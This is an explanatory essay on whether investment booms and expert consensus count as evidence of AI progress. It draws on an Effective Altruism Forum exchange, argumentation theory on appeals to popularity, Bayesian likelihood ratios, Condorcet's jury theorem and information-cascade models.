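# Whether Investment and Expert Consensus Are Good Evidence of Progress in AI

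## What the argument from investment and expert opinion claims

Investors have put very large sums into artificial intelligence (AI), and many of the people who build it expect it to become far more powerful. From these two facts, people often conclude that AI must be advancing quickly, because otherwise it would be unlikely to attract so much money and so many specialists. The Centre for Future Generations reasons this way in *Beyond the AI hype* when it contrasts AI with the dot-com boom of the 1990s. It cites, among other things, the revenue that big AI providers already earn and the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology firms are spending on infrastructure. Morningstar's *Are AI Stocks in a Bubble?* puts that spending at around $750 billion for 2026.

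Critics usually object either that the argument is an *argumentum ad populum*, the fallacy of taking a claim to be true because many people accept it, or that the investment is a bubble, in which investors buy because others are buying. Either objection may be right about some uses of the argument and wrong about others, so a neutral term is useful. An *argument from popularity* is any argument, good or bad, that a claim is true because many people accept it.

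### An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) asked readers to grant at least a 1% chance that artificial superintelligence arrives within five years, and argued that even so small a chance calls for urgent research and precaution. The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people debate how to do the most good with limited resources. A commenter there, an AI researcher writing as fergusq, would not grant the 1%. Fergusq argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, cannot work out what they are unable to do and then learn it efficiently. Fergusq thought that something else entirely was needed, and that progress with these models is therefore no evidence that even *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all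 cognitive tasks, is close.

David Mathers, a commenter who does forecasting work on AI, answered with an argument from investment. He conceded that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have reasons to exaggerate and may believe their own exaggerations. But outside investors, who lose their money if the companies fail, keep funding them under heavy press scrutiny. Mathers was surer that "raising large amounts of money for stuff that obviously won't work is relatively hard" than of any argument from the technical evidence, which he found very difficult to evaluate. The underlying idea, which economists call *revealed preference*, is to infer what people believe or want from what they pay for.

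Mathers claimed less for investment as evidence than people usually do. Investors often back projects that will probably fail, provided success would pay enormously, so their investment cannot show that AGI is likely. Mathers thought AGI would probably not arrive within ten years. He argued only that investment is evidence against a probability as low as one in a thousand, because few people would invest at those odds.

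Fergusq replied that the investors fergusq meets do not understand the technology. At events they sponsor, these investors fund any company with qualified staff and some business experience, whatever AI project it proposes. One acquaintance sold an idea for millions without a product, clients or research. Fergusq's public example was Lovable, a Swedish start-up that builds its product on other companies' language models and had reached a valuation of $6.6 billion. Fergusq also did not expect wiser investors to correct such prices, because betting against an overvalued company is dangerous when nobody knows when its value will fall.

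These are anecdotes, and they concern start-ups and company managers more than the funders of the largest laboratories. In November 2026 Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Those firms can't plausibly be accused of not understanding the technology, but several of them sell chips or computing capacity to AI companies, so some of what they invest may come back to them as orders. Mathers himself said that his argument depends on investors who pay only because they expect the technology to work, and wealthy investors don't always meet that condition.

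### Four conclusions from the same money

The two commenters were also arguing about a rather extreme conclusion. People use investment and expert opinion to support at least four different claims:

1. AI systems are capable now, where *capability* means what a system can do when people test or use it.
2. They are improving fast.
3. They will earn money for the people who finance them.
4. AGI is near.

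WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up 1,300% on the year before. That is decent evidence of present capability, since customers who got nothing from Claude could stop paying. It is weaker evidence of fast improvement, because revenue also grows when more customers take up a product that stays the same. In the same report, Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan observed that radios went from about 10% to 90% penetration in the United States within a decade, while washing machines took several decades. Those adoption rates don't show how quickly either product was improving.

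AI systems can also become more capable without becoming more profitable. If rivals offer similar systems, competition may give customers most of the benefit. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI has already lowered the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that more cuts were possible.

The same distinction applies to expert opinion. Fergusq, who had earlier objected to appeals to authority, cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought that scaling, the practice of building larger models with more data and computing power, would not be enough to reach AGI. An expert can believe this and still think that today's systems are useful and improving every month. Mathers separated the claims more carefully, writing that the funders must expect fairly rapid advancement, whether or not they expect AGI.

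Others conflate profit with AGI. The AI Now Institute, in *The AGI Mythology*, cites a December 2024 report that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. A company could make that much from a very good but narrow product, and a laboratory could build AGI at a loss.

According to the Guardian article *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital wrote that nothing short of AGI would justify the investments now proposed for the coming decade. This could mean either that investors know what they are doing and expect AGI, or that AGI is far off and they are about to lose a great deal of money. The AI researcher David Krueger leaned towards the first reading in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca. He said that investors do take the possibility of AGI within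 a few years seriously and that the spending makes financial sense on that assumption, although he considers it far too dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, warned in the Guardian article that progress could run into an unforeseen obstacle. Krueger and Bengio could both be right under Cahn's premise, since investors can sincerely expect something that does not happen.

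### Share prices, valuations, spending and revenue

"Investment" also covers several quantities that behave differently. A *share price* is the price buyers and sellers agree on at a given moment. Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, at $83 a share. On 19 November 2026 the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. At the closing price, the shares then outstanding had a market value of about $1.3 trillion, by the count in The Paypers. Including the shares that people have rights to receive later raises the value to $1.8 trillion, so two accurate reports that evening could differ by half a trillion dollars.

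Estimates had moved even more in the preceding weeks, after two events that gave no new information about what Claude could do. In early October, prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, then to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 share index fell 6.4% in a day, with some considering $1.1 trillion.

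Some share purchases involve no judgement about AI. The analytics firm Intropic, quoted in Khaleej Times, estimated that index funds would buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. Managers of these funds buy what is in the index, whatever they think of language models. Jake Behan of the fund company Direxion nonetheless called the week "a referendum on AI". Sam Grelck, an analyst at Truist, was more careful in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), where he treated the IPO only as another indication of investors' appetite, not as a verdict on AI.

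A *private valuation* is the figure that a company and a small number of investors agree on in a funding round. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, before counting the new money. Public traders cannot push such a figure down, so it can reflect only the most enthusiastic buyers. *Capital expenditure*, or capex, is what a firm spends on lasting assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Anthropic's computing commitments of nearly $900 billion are promises rather than capex, made to partners such as Amazon and Google, which own data centres and rent out their capacity.

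*Revenue* is what customers pay, and companies often quote it as a *run rate*, a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. Profit is what remains after costs, and the figure depends heavily on the accounting measure. Anthropic reported adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026, while The Week's *The AI bubble* reports a loss of $80 billion by another measure.

Share prices deserve special attention because of the *efficient market hypothesis*, which holds that prices reflect available information, so investors cannot reliably beat the market. Mathers appealed to it in the discussion under Chappell's post. Yarrow Bouchard, another commenter, pointed out that the market can still be wrong under this hypothesis, but a person who disagrees with the market is unlikely to be right more often than the market is. A high share price is then a reasonable estimate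 of future profit, the third claim on the list, but is much weaker evidence for the fourth.

Prices might not reflect the fourth claim at all. The forum post *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* discusses investors who expect *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes living standards or human survival on a large scale. If they think it is close, they have little reason to bet on it, because they expect to be either dead or extremely rich by the time the bet pays out. Prices therefore need not reflect what they believe.

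### Money as a cause and money as a sign

In October 2025, a commenter in the forum thread *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* distinguished finance "as an input towards AGI" from finance as an indicator of it. Investment buys chips and pays researchers even if the investors have poor judgment, but it is evidence of progress only if they knew something about AI.

How much investment contributes to AI progress depends on where the money goes. The thread's author had the impression that about 99% of recent AI capital went into turning language models into products, citing remarks by researchers such as Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, about how little room there was for fundamental research. Another participant pointed to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. The thread's author replied that experiments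 on language models are not the same as fundamental research. Neither side had figures that would settle the dispute, and how much it matters depends on the kind of progress being claimed. Money for existing methods can speed up the improvement of existing systems, but if AGI requires a new idea, as fergusq believes, much of that money may do little to bring it closer.

Confusing the two roles makes the argument circular. Tech Policy Press, in *Examining the Technical Critique That May Pop the AI Bubble*, quotes Matteo Wong of The Atlantic complaining that spending has become the proof that the spending is justified. This objection is fair against anyone who invests because others have invested and then cites the total as evidence. It doesn't weaken the causal argument, because the chips work regardless of why anyone bought them.

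### How far the evidence should move a belief

In probability theory, the *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

The following figures are invented. Someone starts with a 50% probability that AI is improving fast. An investment boom, this person thinks, has a probability of 0.8 if progress is fast and 0.4 if it is slow, which makes the likelihood ratio 2. After seeing a boom, the probability of fast progress is

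(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67, or 67%.

If investors are more excitable, so that a boom has a probability of 0.7 even when progress is slow, the ratio falls to about 1.14 and the probability rises only to 53%. The result differs only because booms happen more often without the progress. Mathers and fergusq disagree about how often that happens. Mathers thinks serious money seldom flows to hopeless projects, while fergusq thinks it does so all the time.

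The result also depends on the starting probability. A likelihood ratio of 2 would raise a sceptic's probability from 0.1% to about 0.2%. To raise it to 1%, the evidence must be roughly ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and a funding round is probably not such strong evidence.

The rule also applies in reverse, so with the first set of invented figures, the absence of a boom would have lowered the probability from 50% to 25%. The commenter who distinguished input from indicator made the same point about markets, arguing that anyone who would expect AGI later after a collapse should expect it sooner after spectacular growth.

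Adding expert opinion to investment strengthens the case only to the extent that the two groups have *independence*, the degree to which people's errors are unrelated because they used different information or methods. If expert agreement also had a ratio of 2 and were fully independent of the investment boom, the two together would raise a probability of 50% to 80%. If the investors had just taken the experts' word, the probability would stay at 67%, however much they invested.

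A second limit is *screening off*, in which known facts make a further piece of evidence uninformative. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, illustrated it in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). A listener assigns a surprising assertion about rocks a 90% probability if it comes from a famous geologist and 10% if it comes from a delinquent teenager. This is sensible when the listener has only the assertion to go on, but the speaker's standing adds very little once the listener fully knows the arguments. In symbols, P(claim | argument and authority) ≈ P(claim | argument).

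Fergusq took this view in an exchange with Mathers, insisting on judging the arguments rather than the people who make them. Mathers agreed that fergusq probably had most of the relevant evidence already, but replied that people can misread evidence and that disagreement from capable people is a reason to allow for that possibility. Evidence fully screens off expert opinion only for someone who has seen what the experts saw and can judge it as well as they can. Many people come close to that position on present capability, because they can use the systems and look up the test results. Investors who have seen a company's private accounts or unreleased models know things the public does not, so their investments may still provide new evidence.

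## When an appeal to what many people believe is a fallacy

Most people who argue about AI haven't seen everything that investors and researchers have, so they must decide how much weight to give other people's beliefs. Critical thinking textbooks usually advise giving those beliefs no weight. The philosopher Douglas Walton thought this too harsh. In *Appeal to Popular Opinion* (1999), he examined dozens of logic textbooks, distinguished eleven subtypes of the argument from popularity, and proposed a way to evaluate each.

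### Walton's schemes and their critical questions

Walton analysed everyday arguments by means of *argumentation schemes*, common patterns of reasoning that come with critical questions for an opponent to ask. Hahn and Hornikx (2016), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, set out his scheme for popular opinion: everybody in a particular reference group accepts a proposition A, therefore A is true, or one should accept it. "Everybody" is an exaggeration, because the critical questions ask only for a large majority:

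1. Does a large majority of the group accept A?
2. Is there other evidence that A is not true?
3. What reason is there to think that this majority is likely to be right?

The conclusion is *defeasible*, meaning that it is reasonable to accept it until a good reason against it appears. Walton and Macagno (2006) similarly described common knowledge as something people accept provisionally while nobody disputes it.

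Walton's scheme for expert opinion is similar. A source E is an expert in a field that includes A, and E asserts A, so A is plausibly true. It has six critical questions:

1. How credible is E as an expert?
2. Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to?
3. What did E say that implies A?
4. Is E personally reliable?
5. Does A agree with what other experts say?
6. Does E have evidence for the assertion?

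Walton and his co-authors added many sub-questions, and a few fit AI rather well. If the field is changing rapidly, is the expert up to date? Is the expert biased? Could the person quoting the expert have left out important qualifications?

### Three views of the argument

Trudy Govier, David Godden and Henrike Jansen are the strictest critics of appeals to popular belief. Jansen (2020), in *The people want it*, quotes Govier's view that wide belief in something is "irrelevant to its rational acceptability". Other critics point out that people long believed the earth was flat and that Hitler's ideas were once very popular. These examples prove that majorities can be wrong, which no defender of these appeals denies, but not that majorities are right no more often than chance.

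Godden has a better argument. Walton described a traveller in an unfamiliar railway station who follows the crowd to find the exit, assuming that they are local people who know the way. Godden would say that the support for following them comes from this assumption, and that adding it makes the argument more than an appeal to numbers. Without it, the size of the crowd is very weak evidence of where the exit is.

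This dispute is partly about what counts as part of the same argument. *Arguments from Popularity* (van Laar, 2023) treats the choice of reference group as part of the argument and the reasons for trusting that group as a separate supporting argument. Either way, anyone who appeals to a majority should give a reason for trusting it.

Jansen mainly criticises political appeals to what many people believe. She thinks that when a politician defends a policy by saying that the people want it, the appeal rests on a rule of democracy and serves to avoid discussion of the policy itself. Arguments about AI progress are factual, so they need a different premise, namely that the majority is likely to be right. Jansen considers that premise fallacious too. She objects that mathematical defences of it assume that each person added to the group is more likely to be right than wrong, which may be false.

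Walton, James Freeman and van Laar take a milder view of such appeals. In *Media Argumentation* (2007), Walton wrote that the appeal to popular opinion seems to be "extremely weak" evidence, but he thought it good enough for an uncontroversial proposition that two people need to settle before they can continue their discussion. According to van Laar, Freeman accepts that popularity can be a mark of truth, but objects when someone concludes that a popular belief *must* be true.

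van Laar also explains why the argument tends to disappoint an opponent even when the group is reliable. It gives no idea why the claim is true, and it doesn't address whatever made the opponent doubt it. A list of investors, however well informed, doesn't answer fergusq's technical objection to language models. According to van Laar, learning that capable people disagree may only give the opponent a reason to look at the question again, without yet changing position.

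That seems right for two people who want to fully resolve a disagreement. But many people need only a reasonable estimate. A translator deciding whether to retrain doesn't need an explanation of how language models learn, as long as the people predicting the models' progress are usually right.

The most favourable view of appeals to popularity comes from Don Dedrick and from Hahn and Hornikx. Dedrick's *Is an Appeal to Popularity a Fallacy of Popularity?* (2019) proposes that teachers of critical thinking drop the fallacy. It takes three tests from Condorcet's jury theorem, a mathematical result about when a majority is more reliable than its members. The claim must offer a choice between exactly two options, the group must be more likely to judge it correctly than incorrectly, and its members must judge independently. Dedrick would presume that a group is competent unless something about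 the particular claim suggests otherwise. He thinks many bad appeals to popularity fail one of these tests, and that calling them fallacies hides which one.

### Popularity as evidence

Hahn and Hornikx evaluate a popular belief as they would any other evidence, by its likelihood ratio. If "acceptance" stands for the fact that most of the group accepts A, the ratio is

P(acceptance | A) / P(acceptance | not A).

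In an example of van Laar's, these two probabilities are 0.66 and 0.33, and the belief's popularity raises the probability of A from 0.4 to 0.57.

Walton's questions fit this formula with some adjustment. When an opponent asks why the majority is likely to be right, the arguer should say how much more often the group accepts true claims than false ones. Hahn and Hornikx connect the question about contrary evidence with P(acceptance | not A), the probability that people would accept a false claim. This connection is a little loose, because contrary evidence, such as a failed test of an AI system, lowers the probability of the claim itself, whatever it shows about the people who believed it.

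The formula also handles answers that are only partly satisfactory. Walton's scheme gives no rule for how far to lower one's belief if the group is fairly well informed and slightly biased. In the formula, each weakness reduces the ratio by some amount. The numbers are usually guesses, but van Laar notes that people can use educated guesses or ranges. Hahn and Hornikx recommend checking how much the conclusion changes with different numbers.

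Hahn and Hornikx hold that an argument is good only if it can change a reasonable person's belief. They give the example "The sun will rise tomorrow, because cheese contains milk." The premise is true and the conclusion is practically certain, but the premise is irrelevant to the conclusion. Likewise, an appeal to popular belief about AI gives someone who knows the test results no reason to change their belief if it adds no evidence beyond those results.

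Another of their examples concerns rival explanations. Suppose that rain and a running sprinkler each have a probability of 10%. With their other figures, seeing a wet lawn raises the probability of rain to 49%. Learning that the sprinkler is on then lowers it to 11%, because the sprinkler is enough to explain the wet lawn.

Hahn and Hornikx also found that Walton's list lacks a question about independence. Walton treated long deliberation by a group as a reason to trust its opinion. Hahn and Hornikx reply that deliberation can also make people's errors more alike, so it helps only if the members learn enough from one another to compensate.

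### How expertise and honesty combine

Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *The appeal to expert opinion*, built a similar model for statements by experts. It is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked variables in which new information about one changes the probabilities of the others. In Hahn and Hornikx's description of the model, the expert's report depends on the truth of the claim, the evidence, and the expert's expertise and trustworthiness. The model includes reports from other experts separately. It combines Walton's questions about credibility and field under expertise, because a person is credible as an expert only in a field they know.

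In two experiments, Harris and colleagues asked people how convincing they found a claim that an expert had supported. The ratings broadly matched the model's predictions. This suggests that people already weigh expertise and honesty in roughly this way, but it does not show that they judge either correctly.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why neither honesty nor expertise can replace the other. An honest expert affirms a claim with a probability of 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the expert's word raises the claim's probability from 50% to 90%. An honest person who knows nothing about the subject can only guess, which leaves the probability at 50%.

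Now suppose there is an even chance that the expert is a salesman who would say "yes" whether or not the claim is true. The probability of hearing "yes" becomes 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.55 if it is false. The ratio falls to about 1.7, so a "yes" raises the probability of the claim from 50% to only 63%. The expert may know as much as before, but the listener can no longer tell whether the statement reflects that knowledge.

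### Four arguments about AI

"Everyone is investing" is weak evidence that a large majority believes AI is progressing. Herman and Oswald (2021), in *Everybody Knows that There Is Something Odd About Ad Populum Arguments*, observe that "everybody" in public debate seldom means everybody, and that "everybody knows" lets a speaker avoid giving evidence. Many people have no money in AI, and many others own AI shares only because an index fund bought them.

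Even people who choose to invest don't all believe the same thing. Dedrick discusses an advertisement that called the Chrysler minivan the best-selling van in America. If each purchase counts as a vote, it is unclear what the buyers voted for, since they were choosing among many vans. Likewise, people who buy AI shares may expect AGI, steady profits or just a higher share price next month.

Some cause other than technical progress is also usually at work. Cheap credit, a rising stock market or fear of missing out can each produce an investment boom, and anyone who knows that one of them is present should treat the boom as weaker evidence of technical progress. "Everyone is investing" is therefore fallacious when it is the whole case for fast progress. It may still deserve a likelihood ratio slightly above 1 if booms are somewhat more common when a technology is improving.

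The headcount would be much better evidence that AI companies can raise more money, because that depends directly on what investors are willing to do. Van Laar gives a comparable example: if nearly everyone in the Netherlands wanted to replace Dutch with Frisian as the national language, and nobody abroad objected, their agreement could itself make the change a good one. But investors' belief that a model can do a task does not make the model capable of it.

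"Informed investors risk their own money" is a more serious argument, because it gives a reason why the group might be right. It resembles one of Walton's subtypes, in which the group is in a special position to know. "Informed" is a claim about expertise, while "their own money" is mostly a claim about honesty, since people who lose by being wrong have little reason to pretend. But a stake alone proves very little, since many gamblers who risk their own money sincerely believe in their systems.

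Whether investors are risking their own money on their own judgement has to be checked case by case. A fund manager may be risking clients' money, and a chip manufacturer may get part of its investment back when the company it funds buys its chips. If ten funds rely on the same company presentation, their agreement is little stronger as evidence than one fund's judgement.

When the description does fit, the argument can soundly support the claim that AI companies have a realistic chance of large profits. It becomes fallacious when someone concludes instead that AGI is near. Mathers avoided this fallacy by drawing a much more modest conclusion.

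"Most AI researchers think so" combines both of Walton's schemes, and its strength as evidence depends partly on what the researchers think. "AI is advancing quickly" fails Dedrick's two-option test because people can disagree about what counts as quick. "AGI will exist by 2035" has only two possible answers, but researchers who define AGI differently may be answering different questions. The claim that most researchers agree also needs support, and Jansen warns that even a proper poll can have serious methodological problems.

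The harder test is whether the people who hold a belief are competent to judge it. Dedrick cites a survey of 26,492 people in 24 countries, in which 61% said they believed in intelligent alien civilisations. He gives this majority no weight because there is no reason to think anyone is competent to judge whether such civilisations exist. A well-known equation for estimating their number has seven variables, and scientists may be able to approximate only two.

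AI researchers have some knowledge relevant to forecasting AGI, because they can test present systems and compare them with earlier ones. But no researcher has seen AGI arrive, and skill at building models doesn't obviously make someone good at predicting dates. Agreement among most researchers is therefore good evidence of what current systems can do, provided they have used recent ones. It is also fairly good evidence of the direction of progress, but considerably weaker evidence of the year in which AGI will appear. The argument becomes fallacious when someone uses researchers' authority on current systems to support a claim about when AGI will appear.

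"The heads of AI companies say so" is an appeal to expert opinion and hardly an argument from popularity, because there are so few of them. They have relevant expertise, since they can see unreleased models and internal test results, but they may be biased. Dedrick considers an advertisement saying that more than 250,000 hairdressers believe in L'Oréal's hair colouring. He says hairdressers may well be experts on hair dye, but a reader could still discount their opinion if the company gives them incentives.

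The salesman example applies here almost unchanged, and it shows how little agreement among executives can add. Suppose the claim starts with a probability of 50% and three executives affirm it. If their incentives and honest errors are unrelated, their statements together raise the probability to 84%. If they share an interest, so that they are either all honest or all selling, the probability rises only to 63%, the same as after one executive's statement.

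A statement against the speaker's interest is much stronger evidence than one that serves it. In the same example, only an honest expert would deny the claim, so one denial lowers its probability from 50% to 10%. An executive who admits that the next model is disappointing therefore deserves more attention than one who calls it astonishing. Warnings that a product is dangerous are harder to classify, because they may hurt the company by inviting regulation but also signal to investors that the product is powerful.

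An executive can partly overcome the problem by publishing evidence that outsiders can check. Without that evidence, "they say so" is a good reason to investigate and perhaps to adjust a belief slightly, but using it as proof is a fallacy. The fallacy is worse when the person making the argument treats a request for evidence as disrespect for the experts.

### When the charge of fallacy is itself a mistake

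Calling an argument *ad populum* does not show that the belief is false, or even that its popularity is no evidence for it. Dedrick recalls an example from the logicians Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, in which everyone in a community believes that the fish in a nearby lake are contaminated. A visitor who has learned to spot fallacies would still be unwise to eat the fish.

van Laar thinks the charge is useful as the start of a discussion, in which the critic has to say what went wrong. The claim about the group may be false, or the conclusion may be stronger than the group's reliability allows. The kind of argument may be out of place in that discussion. A speaker may also be using the crowd to avoid the real question, or to make a doubter feel like a crank.

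His main example is a 2015 speech by the Dutch politician Geert Wilders, who said that the whole of the Netherlands saw the arrival of Syrian asylum seekers as a coming catastrophe. Opponents replied that most citizens had voted for representatives who favoured a much more lenient policy. They identified a false premise, which they would not have done by just calling the argument a fallacy. A critic of the AI argument could be as specific by showing, for instance, that an investor was spending other people's money.

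Sceptics about AI also appeal to popularity. "Most experts doubt it" has the same form as "most experts expect it", and Walton's scheme has a negative version: everybody in the group rejects A, therefore A is false. The same questions apply to this version. If researchers are poor judges of when AGI will arrive, their predictions that it won't arrive by a given date are also unreliable. A sceptic who dismisses an optimistic majority as a crowd can't then rely on a pessimistic majority of the same people, unless there is some reason to think they are better at one kind of judgement than the other.

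Walton asks what the experts said that implies the conclusion, and this question applies to Fergusq's survey of experts on scaling. The experts doubted that one method would reach AGI. That implies AGI is far away only if no other method is likely to succeed soon, which is a separate claim on which the same experts might disagree. Most experts can also fail to support a claim without rejecting it. If 30% of researchers expected AGI by some date, 20% expected it not to arrive by then and the rest were undecided, most would not expect AGI by that date, but it would be wrong to say that most thought it would not arrive.

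## Why many judgements can be better than one, and when they are not

Dedrick's three tests for an appeal to popularity come from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem is the best mathematical reason to take a majority seriously. But it assumes that people's mistakes are unrelated, and people who invest in AI or study it often read the same papers and listen to the same few people.

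### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that n judges choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and that n is odd, so there are no ties. Each judge is right with the same probability p, and whether one judge is right has no bearing on whether another is. The probability that the majority is right is then

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n.

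Each term is the probability that exactly k judges are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick those k judges from the n. *Jury Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the modern version of the theorem. If p is greater than ½, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1.

If each judge is right 60% of the time, a panel of three reaches the right verdict 65% of the time, a panel of 11 does so 75% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so 98% of the time. If each judge is right only 51% of the time, the panel needs about 10,000 members to reach 98%.

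Adding two judges to a panel makes its majority verdict more accurate if each judge is independently right with a probability of 0.6. The new judges can change the verdict only if it was decided by one vote, in which case all the earlier votes but one cancel out. They correct a wrong verdict if the remaining judge was wrong and both of them are right, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. They overturn a right verdict if that judge was right and both of them are wrong, which is less likely, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096.

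By the same arithmetic, when each judge is right less than half the time, a larger panel is less likely to be right. If p is 0.4, a panel of 11 is right 25% of the time and a panel of 101 only 2% of the time. People who are usually right can still be wrong more than half the time on a particular kind of question if the evidence they all see is misleading. For example, an impressive demonstration of an AI system that fails in ordinary use could mislead both experts and amateurs.

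Adding weaker judges can also make a group less accurate, even if each is right more often than not. If an expert who is right 80% of the time joins two people who are right 55% of the time, and all three vote independently, the majority is right only 70% of the time, so it would be better to ask the expert alone. A hundred generalist investors who agree with each other are therefore not necessarily a better guide than a few specialists who disagree with them.

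The theorem gives the majority's accuracy before anyone has voted. Once the votes are known, the strength of the evidence depends only on how many more votes one side has than the other. If p is 0.6, each vote for a claim multiplies its odds by 1.5 and each vote against divides them by 1.5. A vote of 51 to 50 is therefore no better evidence than a vote of 6 to 5, and either raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 60%.

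A vote of 76 to 24, however, would multiply the odds by 1.5^52, which is more than a billion. Fergusq's survey on scaling had a majority of that size, but it doesn't justify such a large increase in confidence. So the experts' errors must be related to some extent, and the important question is how closely.

### What shared errors cost

People can make the same mistake without communicating. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they may still have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. Two forecasters who have never met may both extrapolate from the same chart of AI test scores, and if the chart is misleading, both will be wrong.

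This makes Condorcet's conditions hard to satisfy together. The judges' errors are independent only once we account for everything the judges share. That includes any misleading evidence, and judges who rely on misleading evidence may no longer be right more than half the time.

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a more realistic theorem, in which the shared circumstances can be helpful or misleading. It assumes that helpful circumstances are at least as common as equally misleading ones. A larger group is still more reliable, but never infallible. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the circumstances are helpful, plus half the probability that they are neutral.

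For example, suppose that all the judges rely on the same evidence. The evidence is helpful 80% of the time, and each judge then has a 70% chance of being right. The other 20% of the time it is misleading, and the chance falls to 30%. A single judge is right 62% of the time, a panel of 11 is right 75% of the time, and a panel of 101 is right 80% of the time. A panel of a million is also right 80% of the time, because adding judges can't make up for misleading evidence.

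For numerical forecasts, such as the year in which AGI will arrive, there is a convenient measure of this loss. Suppose that n forecasters are equally accurate on average and that the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. If the errors of one forecaster have variance σ², the error of the group's average has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

An average of m fully independent forecasts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would be just as accurate:

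effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Forecasters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If each forecaster's date for AGI is typically off by ten years, the average of a thousand independent forecasts would typically be off by about four months. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of just 0.1, the average would typically be off by more than three years, because it is only about as accurate as the average of ten independent forecasts. Adding more forecasters would barely help, since with a correlation of ρ, the average can never be more accurate than that of 1/ρ independent forecasts, which is ten in this case.

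A correlation of 0.1 is a modest assumption. In the example of helpful and misleading evidence, the correlation between one judge being right and the other being right is about 0.11, even though they never influence each other. The correlation among people who forecast AGI is hard to measure because nobody can calculate their errors until AGI arrives, but it is very unlikely to be close to zero.

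Opinion leaders have a similar effect. Dedrick describes how a large population can be reduced to a much smaller number of independent judges when many people take their beliefs from the same person. He adds that opposite biases among leaders may roughly cancel out, so the worst case is when all the leaders are biased the same way, as the heads of AI companies may be.

### How a crowd can copy its way to the wrong answer

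Condorcet's judges decide independently, whereas investors usually act one after another and can see what others have done. In an *information cascade*, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own information. Two papers from 1992 showed that even rational people can do this.

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagined 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine people have a tip for B, but the one person with a tip for A happens to choose first and goes to A.

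The second person's tip for B cancels out the first person's tip for A, which leaves only A's slight initial advantage, so the second person also goes to A. The second person would have gone there with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision. All 100 people end up at A, although together they had overwhelming evidence for B. If the second person had followed the tip for B anyway, everyone after them would have gone to B.

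*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a model that gives the probability of such a mistake. The model can be applied to investors who decide in turn whether to fund a technology that is equally likely to work or fail. Suppose each investor has private information that is right 60% of the time, can see what earlier investors did but not why, and tosses a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

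1. The first investor has only private information, and follows it.
2. The second investor can tell from the first one's choice what the first one knew. If the second investor's own information agrees, the second makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out and the second investor tosses a coin.
3. Suppose that both invested. The probability of this is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 0.48 if the technology works and 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 0.28 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.7, so the third investor's probability that the technology works rises from 50% to 63%. Bad private news would lower it only to 53%, so the third investor invests whatever the private news is.
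4. The fourth investor knows this, so the third investment provides no new information. The fourth investor faces the same decision as the third and also invests, as does everyone after that.

Two refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way. If the first two investors choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

If the technology works, the first two choices have a 48% chance of starting a correct cascade and a 28% chance of starting a wrong one. In the remaining 24% of cases, the process starts again with the same odds. The chance that the crowd settles on the wrong answer is therefore 0.28 / (0.48 + 0.28), or about 37%. The chance is the same if the technology doesn't work. Cascades also start quickly, and the chance that ten investors decide without starting one is below 0.1%.

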